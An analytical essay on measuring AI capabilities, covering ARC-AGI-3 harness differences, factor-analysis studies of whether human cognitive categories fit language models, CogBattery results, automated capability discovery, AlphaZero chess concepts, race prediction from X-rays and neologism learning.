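ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses, the standard one and a provider adapter. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra's two best-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different harnesses and different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the harnesses at equal settings and adds two results that ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, as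 reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra's score differs by 45 points between low and maximum reasoning effort with the standard harness, but hardly changes with the adapter. The adapter was also both better and cheaper, costing about $17,000 for the run at maximum effort compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

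The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. ARC Prize's results table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. According to Faisal, Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, scoring 81.2 percent to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the test setup in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, which at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company retained the reasoning and condensed old context. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers the technical setup part of what any benchmark measures, while ARC Prize defended a standard setup as the fair way to compare companies. Zeng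 and colleagues used a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33 to 95.35 percent with the same weights, although they reran games that had gone badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score.

If the aim is to compare AI systems with people under the same conditions, OpenAI has the better case on whether a model should keep its reasoning between moves. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and nobody in the baseline had to write notes and forget everything else. The argument does not extend to every harness. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as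 the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The standard harness gives every model the same interface, which helps when comparing companies. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results, each labelled with its harness, and a cognitive profile would need the same label. Without it, if a system rose fifty percentiles, readers couldn't tell whether the model had improved or someone had rewritten the software around it.

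### Faculties without good tests

Burnell and colleagues point to useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but many of the good ones are fully public, so models may have trained on the answers. When they announced the framework, they also launched a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, inviting outside researchers to write tests for five faculties that lack good ones: metacognition, attention, learning, social cognition and executive functions.

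The hackathon had one track for each of the five faculties and ran from March 17 to April 16, 2026. Participants designed new tests and tried them on frontier models. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. DeepMind promised the results for June 1.

In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes entering two benchmarks as part of a two-person team, one for metacognition and one for executive functions. Metacognition had interested zxsimon most at first, but the team won a track prize for executive functions.

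A good entry completes only part of the protocol. Kaggle's platform lets an entrant see how several AI models do on a new test, but calculating a percentile also requires giving the test to a representative sample of people and keeping the questions private. DeepMind started a second contest in November to accompany *Humanity's First Exam*. The contest lasts three weeks and offers $50,000 for tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It should produce more questions, but it targets failures and won't necessarily cover the five neglected faculties.

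### When no person can take the test

To calculate a percentile, testers divide the number of people the system beats by the number who took the test. The percentile is uninformative when everyone fails the test. If 1,000 people had one second to multiply each pair of twenty-digit numbers in their heads, presumably none would get any right. A system that got a tenth of the answers right and one that got them all right would both rank above all 1,000 people, so the percentile could not distinguish them.

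LiDAR perception presents a different problem because people can't attempt the task in the form the machine receives it. With no human test-takers, the system's percentile is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Placing the system at either the 100th percentile or zero would imply a comparison with people that never took place.

Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem for one ability that people lack, receiving text directly, which their taxonomy includes under perception. Language models receive text as numerical codes for pieces of words, whereas people have to see it or feel it in braille. The paper's minimum standard for an AGI is that it understands a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye. The comparison is possible because the person and the model receive the same words and can answer the same questions about them.

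People can't read raw laser timings as they can read text on a printed page. A person looking at the same street can also judge distances, but from the light that reaches their eyes, which is different information. The protocol therefore gives no percentile for interpreting the laser data itself, and testers need another standard.

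## Testing whether human categories describe AI systems

The categories in a cognitive profile come from research on people. When a tester reports that a model has a weak memory because it did badly on a set of memory tasks, the tester is assuming that those tasks belong together in a model as they do in a person. Researchers can check this by applying the statistical methods that produced the human categories to AI models' scores. If memory is a distinct ability in AI models, scores on memory tasks should correlate more with one another than with scores on tests of attention or reasoning.

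The memory tasks need to correlate with each other, and more strongly than they correlate with tests of other abilities. Kearns (2025) explains why in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using mathematics benchmarks as an example. If two benchmarks measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if both correlate just as strongly with a history quiz, the scores are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Psychologists call the first requirement convergent validity and the second discriminant validity, and a test needs both to have construct validity.

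### What the numbers mean

A hypothetical example shows how factor analysis separates the two cases. Suppose a few hundred models take two memory tests and two reasoning tests. A factor loading measures how strongly a test's scores depend on a factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the squared loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains.

In the first case, memory and reasoning are distinct. All four tests load at 0.6 on a general factor. The memory tests also load at 0.6 on a memory factor, and the reasoning tests at 0.6 on a reasoning factor. The two memory tests share two factors, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. A memory test and a reasoning test share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.36. In the second case, there is only a general factor, and every test loads on it at 0.85.

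| | Distinct abilities | General factor only |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two memory tests | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Correlation between a memory test and a reasoning test | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Variation explained by the general factor | 36% | 72% |

A researcher who gave only the two memory tests would see the same correlation in both cases and could easily conclude that models have a memory faculty.

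The correlations in the "distinct abilities" column also fit a description with no general factor, in which each pair of tests loads at 0.85 on its own factor and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Both descriptions produce the same correlations, so researchers cannot use the data to choose between them. Whether a study reports a general factor therefore depends partly on which kind of description the researchers chose to fit.

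### One general factor or several skills

Ryan Burnell, who later led the DeepMind framework, was among the first to try this on language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82 percent of the variation, and they interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

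The three factors matched human categories only loosely. Burnell had labelled each task in advance with the human ability it seemed to require, but of the three tasks labelled as domain knowledge, two grouped with comprehension and one with reasoning. Twenty-nine AI models is also a very small sample for this kind of analysis. The factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

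Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more data and tested the human categories more directly. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates and other redundant entries, which left 591. They then assigned the leaderboard's tests to abilities from CHC theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and checked whether the scores followed that division. They could not get an acceptable fit with those categories, but the scores did fit a model with a general factor, on which every test loaded heavily, and a smaller factor that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variation.

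In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed a more recent sample of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks are largely redundant, and adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. The tests are a set of visual pattern puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning.

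They expected each test to correlate with an existing benchmark that seemed to require the same ability. The pattern puzzles did correlate with ARC-AGI-2, at 0.87, though only six models had both scores. Across ten models, the box search correlated with its counterpart at 0.43 and the card sorting at 0.24, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the average of the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. So the evidence was again much better for overall ability than for particular abilities.

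Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict all this in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including specialised question answering, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. When they removed 30 percent of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the results. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated and rotated them so that each would load strongly on a limited set of tasks. This tends to divide a general factor among the others, so their eight skills may be compatible with the single dominant factor found in another study. The eight skills also do not much resemble human faculties, and none of them is memory or attention. Two question-answering tests fell under different skills, while symbolic arithmetic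 fell under the same skill as judging whether summaries were faithful, apparently because both depend on getting details exactly right.

### How much of the general factor is model size

Differences in size among AI models can make their scores on different tasks correlate. The largest models in these studies can have hundreds of times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, and larger models usually do better on most tasks. Similarly, if a psychologist tested four-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds in one sample, nearly everything would correlate because the older children would be better at nearly everything.

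Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. A conventional factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. Model size accounted for about 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was a stand-in for size, and that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac probably was too.

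I would expect size to matter a good deal, but the thesis supports a weaker conclusion than that.

 

After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Unlike the conventional statistical model, the one Kearns prefers includes the AI models' size and rescales the scores to allow for the S-shaped way in which accuracy usually rises with ability. Together, these changes replaced the dominant factor with three factors that accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. Rescaling alone gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent), so it seems to account for most of the change. This suggests that the dominance of a general factor depends partly on the units in which testers record success.

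Parameter count also doesn't fully measure what went into a model, since two models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that benchmarks may correlate because they all reflect the computation used in training, which grows with both model size and data. They also note that many of the thousands of models on public leaderboards derive from a few originals. Such models resemble members of a few large families more than unrelated people.

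Larger models might be better at everything because size gives them some general ability, or because many separate abilities all improve with more training. Correlations can't distinguish these explanations, so even a close link between the general factor and model size would not prove that the factor is an illusion. Neither explanation supports a list of ten faculties.

### CogBattery

Unlike most of the studies above, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that psychologists designed to isolate human faculties. It adapted 13 of these tasks to text and gave them to 54 models from 23 families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The tasks came from research on working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for events and studied material), social reasoning and metacognition. It compared the models' results on each task with published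 human data.

In many cases, the models at first seemed to resemble people. In the 2-back task, for example, the test-taker reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some of the non-matching letters are lures, designed to look like matches. Both people and models wrongly accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters. However, the models also accepted about a third of the ordinary non-matching letters, which people rarely did. Reporting only the lure effect would have hidden this larger difference.

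| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: ordinary non-matching letters accepted | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop: loss of accuracy when a colour word conflicts with the colour to be named | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Digit span: advantage of repeating digits forward over backward | 4.7 points | 41.9 points |
| False belief: questions about a character's mistaken belief answered correctly | 98.3% | 77.2% |
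| Confidence: how well it separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Results varied a lot around the averages. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters that did not use extended reasoning, the differences from people on the Stroop task and on confidence were small and statistically uncertain, but these models still made more false matches than people in the 2-back task. Larger models were not consistently closer to people across the 13 tasks.

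The metacognition results show that a test can easily measure something other than the ability it is named after. In one task, the models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then placed a low or high wager on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always placed the same wager, including one that classified 86.7 percent of the strings correctly. Much of the models' apparent failure to judge their own answers was a preference for a label. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the wagers A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested nearly always chose the same letter, whichever amount it stood for.

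Stated confidence was also misleading. Hou and colleagues measured the probabilities the models assigned to the two possible answers before producing one. In the 41 models where this worked well, the probabilities separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence on the same questions. A tester could thus report that these models were worse than people at metacognition if they measured stated confidence, or slightly better if they measured the probabilities.

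Hou and colleagues then tested the groups and found that, on average, tasks from the same group correlated no more strongly than tasks from different groups (difference −0.02, uncertainty interval −0.09 to 0.07).

They also ran a prediction test, setting aside one family of models at a time and predicting its score on each task from its general performance on the other twelve tasks. They then added its results on the other tasks in the same group, to see whether, for example, a family's scores on two working-memory tasks helped to predict its score on the third. This reduced the prediction error by 3 percent, but the uncertainty ranged from a 6 percent increase to a 6 percent decrease.

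Hou and colleagues compared the psychologists' categories with all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. About 15 percent of these arbitrary groupings predicted at least as well as the psychologists' categories, which is too many to rule out luck. Hou and colleagues note that this does not show that the psychologists' categories and arbitrary groupings are equivalent.

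The test could also have missed a pattern because it was too weak. To check this, the researchers simulated scores in which the groups were about as distinct as in a sample of 345 people who had done five of the tasks. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5 percent of random groupings matched the true one, so the test would probably have detected groups that distinct. But the human estimate was imprecise, and the difference between people and models on those five tasks was not statistically reliable. In a second human sample, with three memory tasks, the result depended on how the researchers scored one of them. Under the original scoring, the tasks from the same group correlated less than the others even in people.

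### What CogBattery leaves open

The memory tasks are the weakest part of the study. The word lists, letters and earlier answers stayed visible to the models, so only the people had to remember them. The models unsurprisingly recalled more words on the first attempt at a list of 16 (13.5, compared with 7.2 for people). Because these tasks did not require the models to use memory, the lack of correlation among them is poor evidence against a memory faculty. The text versions, which no people took, also removed the time pressure that makes several of the control tasks hard for people.

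The models were small by current standards. The largest had 141 billion parameters, only three used extended reasoning, and the study included no closed models from the leading companies. Haznitrama and colleagues offer some evidence that stronger models might give different results. They compared which versions of their tasks were hardest for each of ten models and for 11 people. The patterns of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched those of the people about as well as the people's patterns matched one another, while the other eight models showed little or no match.

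A poor score on the same "working memory" test could mean forgetting in a person and a failure to use visible information in a model. In the box-search task, people improved from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so much of their difficulty was remembering those moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the hardest version with images.

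### Parts within a model

A general factor across AI models is compatible with separate mechanisms for memory and reasoning that both improve with training. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have better engines and better brakes than cheap ones, so engine and brake quality would correlate across a sample of cars. A factor analysis might then find a single factor of overall quality, even though engines and brakes are separate systems. Conversely, if some developers train on a lot of computer code and others on a lot of legal text, coding and law may appear as separate factors even if each model handles both with the same mechanism.

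Researchers have to look inside a single model to find its parts. *UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tried something like this with mathematics problems rewritten to require different abilities, such as noticing a missing condition or reasoning backward from an answer. It represented each solution as a pattern of active features. Any two kinds of problem shared between 82 and 97 percent of these features, and the remaining features identified the kind of problem with a precision of 0.72. The features therefore seem to form a large common core with small specialised additions.

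However, this is only weak evidence about the six models Liu and colleagues studied. They obtained the features by feeding the models' written solutions into a much smaller model of their own, so they did not observe the original models' internal activity. They also used only mathematics and treated each type of rewriting as a separate ability, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

Experiments that change a model are more promising. Sühr and colleagues note that AI researchers can alter a model's training, inputs or parameters and measure how its scores change, which psychologists mostly cannot do with people. If disabling one component ruined a model's performance on many different memory tasks but left its reasoning intact, that would be much better evidence for a memory faculty than any correlation across models. Such a result would resemble the dissociations seen in patients with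 brain injuries, who lose one ability but keep another.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues go further, concluding that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychological tests, they argue, are likewise calibrated on a particular population, and a score may not mean the same thing outside it.

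The central requirement is measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. In the simplest version, a score on a test item equals *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *ξ* is the test-taker's level of the underlying trait, *λ* is the item's loading on that trait, *α* is a constant and *ε* is noise. Invariance holds if a person and a model with the same *ξ* have the same chance of every possible score. If *λ* differs between people and models, the item is a better indicator of the trait in one population than in the other.

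One item from a personality questionnaire illustrates the problem. It is meant to measure open-mindedness, and asks how far test-takers agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 percent.

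The example is clear but doesn't prove much about cognitive tests. Test-takers describe themselves in a personality questionnaire, whereas a mathematics problem has a right answer. The 100 sets of answers also came from one model and differed only because of randomness in how it generates text, so their variation isn't comparable to the differences between 470 people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and they list defining the proper population of models as an open problem.

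They identify a real weakness in the cognitive profile. If a system answered more of these questions correctly than 62 percent of the sample, it doesn't follow that the system reasons better than 62 percent of people. That conclusion requires measurement invariance, or some other evidence that the questions measure reasoning in both people and the system. The same problem arises when comparing AI models. One popular benchmark contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer can raise a model's average considerably by training it on law, though it would be odd to say that the model had become more intelligent in general.

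One reply is that a taxonomy can usefully organise tasks even if its headings do not name parts of a model. Maimon and colleagues take this position about their own factors. They call their analogy with psychological testing mathematical rather than cognitive, and use "skill" only to describe how models behave. They could still use the factors to estimate a model's results on all 44 tasks from its results on 12 well-chosen ones, with fairly small errors. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably under some conditions, particularly when the models learned from the same data.

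This reply is a partial defense of the DeepMind taxonomy, because the taxonomy describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. A company that wants an assistant to remember customers' requests can test whether it does, regardless of whether the assistant has anything like a human memory.

But under this defence, faculties lose some of their appeal. If AI models' scores on different memory tasks do not correlate, a good average on ten of them is little help in predicting the score on an eleventh, and a profile only summarizes the tasks that testers happened to include. To claim more, testers would have to show that results under a heading predict performance on new tasks under the same heading better than the system's overall score does. The five groups in CogBattery did not reliably pass that test, and the ten DeepMind faculties would need to pass it on stronger models, with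 memory tasks that require the models to remember information.

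## Finding capabilities a taxonomy misses

Engineers deliberately built the two capabilities that Burnell and colleagues give as examples, LiDAR perception and native image generation, so nobody had to search for them. A capability that a system acquires in training without anyone intending it is much harder to find. Testers usually work from a list of known capabilities and rarely test for anything else. If a dangerous capability is missing from the list, the public may encounter it before the developer does.

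### Scores that known abilities do not predict

If a set of abilities explains how models perform, it should also predict their scores on a new test. A tester can estimate each model's level on the abilities in the set, use those levels to predict its score on the new test, and compare the prediction with the result. Large errors suggest that the test requires something outside the set, which the tester then has to identify.

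Maimon and colleagues tested whether the eight factors they had extracted from 60 models and 44 tasks could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. They set aside one task at a time, recalculated the factors from the other 43, and used the scores of 12 varied models on the omitted task to estimate how much it depended on each factor. They then predicted the scores of the remaining 48 models. For tasks that resembled others in the set, the predictions correlated with the real scores at more than 0.85. The predictions were worse for bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering exercises, and the researchers took this as a sign that their set of skills was incomplete.

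They also rated how much each task added to the others. Judging whether a film review is positive added little, because results on other tasks already predicted performance on it. Graduate-level science questions were among the most distinctive tasks. Even the distinctive tasks did not produce a ninth factor.

When Maimon and colleagues fitted the eight factors to 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the average error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They concluded that the newer models had improved within the same set of skills. Their results don't establish this, because a new ability that the factors leave out could also raise the error this much.

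The method can miss abilities mainly because factor analysis keeps what tests have in common and treats the rest as noise. If only one of the 44 tasks required some unknown ability, that ability would be counted as noise, along with the effects of ambiguous wording and leaked answers. A new factor could appear only if several tasks required the same unknown ability, and people would have to write those tasks without knowing that the ability existed. The analysis also could not have detected LiDAR perception, because all 44 were language tasks.

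### One model inventing tests for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to find what they call "unknown unknowns", meaning things that the people who write benchmarks do not think to include. In their method, one AI model, the "scientist", invents tasks and another, the "subject", attempts them. The same model can play both roles. The program starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then goes through these steps thousands of times:

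1. The scientist receives a random selection of tasks from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, including instructions and a way to score the answers.
2. It checks the code for errors and adjusts the difficulty according to how well the subject does.
3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the new family if it overlaps too much with them.
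4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed some very simple tasks. For example, when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

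Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. The reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic grader's (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The grader was somewhat too generous, and it was less reliable on tasks that people rated as very difficult. This is a serious weakness in a search for capabilities beyond human ones, because tasks that test such capabilities are likely to be the hardest to grade.

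Even one of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks wrong. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. It described a pyramid 3 units high with its base flat on the ground, then gave the object's total height as 5 units. Both heights could be right if the pyramid stood on a block 2 units high, but the answer does not mention a block.

The choice of scientist also affects what the search finds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the program found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, including quantum-inspired biology and reasoning based on synesthesia. When GPT-4o wrote tasks for Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, the broad categories were similar to those GPT-4o had produced for itself. The results may therefore reflect the model that writes the tasks as much as the one that attempts them. Lu and colleagues suggest using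 several scientists for this reason.

Using several scientist models would broaden the search, but they all learned mainly from human writing and will tend to propose tasks that a person could have described. For example, Claude proposed the task of designing a language for underwater creatures that use echolocation. GPT-4o could do this by writing well about echolocation. The search could not have detected an ability to locate objects by sound, because every task was a single exchange in text.

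### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can also look inside a model for unfamiliar knowledge before they have a test for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself.

Before AlphaZero makes a move, it explores many continuations, prefers one and rejects the others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the preference. They recorded the network's internal activity in each position as a list of numbers, *z*. They then searched for a second list, *v*, made up mostly of zeros, for which the product *v* · *z* was higher at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones.

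For example, suppose *z* is (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 1) in a rejected one. If *v* is (0, 1, 0), the products are 5 and 3, so *v* picks out whatever the second number represents. In the real network, *z* had as many as 16,384 numbers, and the researchers did not know in advance what any *v* would represent.

Many candidates represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept mattered, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games, and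 kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four of the world's best players then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

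| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

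These results are encouraging, but the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves after seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players this strong are less susceptible to it. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with copies trained on random positions, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped settle the question.

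The method also misses any concept that a single list of numbers cannot represent. More worryingly, the first filter discards anything that the earlier version of AlphaZero cannot learn from examples, which may include the concepts furthest from human ones. Chess is also unusually easy to search, because researchers can compare against a large archive of expert human games and reliably tell good moves from bad. Even a new chess idea would fit under problem solving in most of the taxonomies, so it would not count as a new faculty.

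### Race in X-rays

Researchers sometimes discover a capability while investigating something else. Earlier work had found that AI systems reading chest X-rays were more likely to miss disease in Black and female patients than in white and male ones, even when the systems had only the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) investigated whether such systems could recognise a patient's race, which radiologists widely assumed was almost impossible.

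Researchers trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They measured success as the chance that a model would rank a random member of a racial group above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including those from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

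Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations. Predictions from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and predictions from patients' diagnoses scored at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build raised the score only to about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole. The models even did well on images filtered so heavily that people could not make out any anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the models were detecting.

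A later study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, suggests that its models inferred race indirectly, from other characteristics that tend to differ between racial groups in large samples. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including on data from other hospitals, but they were much less accurate for race, and their race predictions transferred poorly between hospitals. Indirect inference may partly explain the X-ray results too, but the X-ray models did transfer between hospitals, and the measured characteristics explained little of their success. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

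Radiologists cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray, so they cannot tell when a diagnostic system is using it. Gichoya and colleagues called this "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". Nobody would have tested whether AI could detect race in X-rays if researchers had kept assuming it was impossible.

Accidental discovery is hard to turn into a method. Somebody has to notice an anomaly and decide to pursue it, and the right data must already exist. Gichoya and colleagues could train their models only because hospitals had recorded patients' race. If X-rays also reveal something that no hospital records, the same kind of experiment couldn't find it.

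### New words for machine concepts

All four approaches rely on human ideas about what is worth looking for. People wrote the tasks behind the eight factors and most of the text from which the "scientist" models learned, and hospitals record race because people consider it important. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) shows that many human chess concepts can be recovered even from AlphaZero's network, which was trained without any human games. However, a search limited to human concepts will not find any others.

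*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that the names researchers choose make this problem worse. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment, but it may differ in ways nobody has checked. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts, partly to remind researchers that they don't yet understand those concepts.

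They also built a small demonstration. They added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. To define the word, they had the model Gemma write several responses to each request and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the best and worst. The word thus stood for whatever Gemma rated as good. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Their example of the opposite is a refusal to provide a recipe for tiramisu. Gemma had often given its own refusals the lowest scores, so the new word had captured something about how Gemma scores responses.

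One objection to training new words is that people can already describe any concept in ordinary language if they use enough words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible, but point out that discussing houses would be awkward if people had to describe one each time. Their reply is convincing about how a short name makes a concept easier to discuss, but less convincing about discovery, because researchers still need examples that show the concept before they can train the word.

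In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and asked Gemma to explain them. They then replaced each new word with Gemma's explanation to see whether it had the same effect. On average, the new words moved Gemma's responses 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples, and Gemma's explanations moved them 83 percent of the way.

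Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Apparently both models can interpret "lack" as "brief", though hardly anyone would use it that way.

The researchers chose brevity themselves, so the strange word they found referred to a human concept. They came closer to a machine concept when they trained another word on responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability. They selected these responses by probability, so nobody had to describe what the responses had in common. A word trained this way could stand for something that has no human name, but it could also stand for a mixture of familiar qualities, such as fluency and length.

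## Deciding whether a capability is really new

An unfamiliar capability does not always need a new entry in a taxonomy. A pocket calculator multiplies far faster than a schoolchild and uses a different method, but nobody would propose a new faculty to explain this. Whether a capability needs a new entry depends on how it differs from what people can do, and there are roughly five possibilities.

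| What differs | Example | What the taxonomy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A model adds numbers by steps that people don't use | No change |
| Range | AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person | A longer scale |
| Input | A self-driving car interprets laser returns | At most an entry under perception |
| Output | A model produces text without a hand or a voice | At most an entry under generation |
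| Function | A system achieves a kind of result that no entry describes | Possibly a new faculty |

One capability can differ in several of these ways at once, as text perception does.

### What a system does and how it does it

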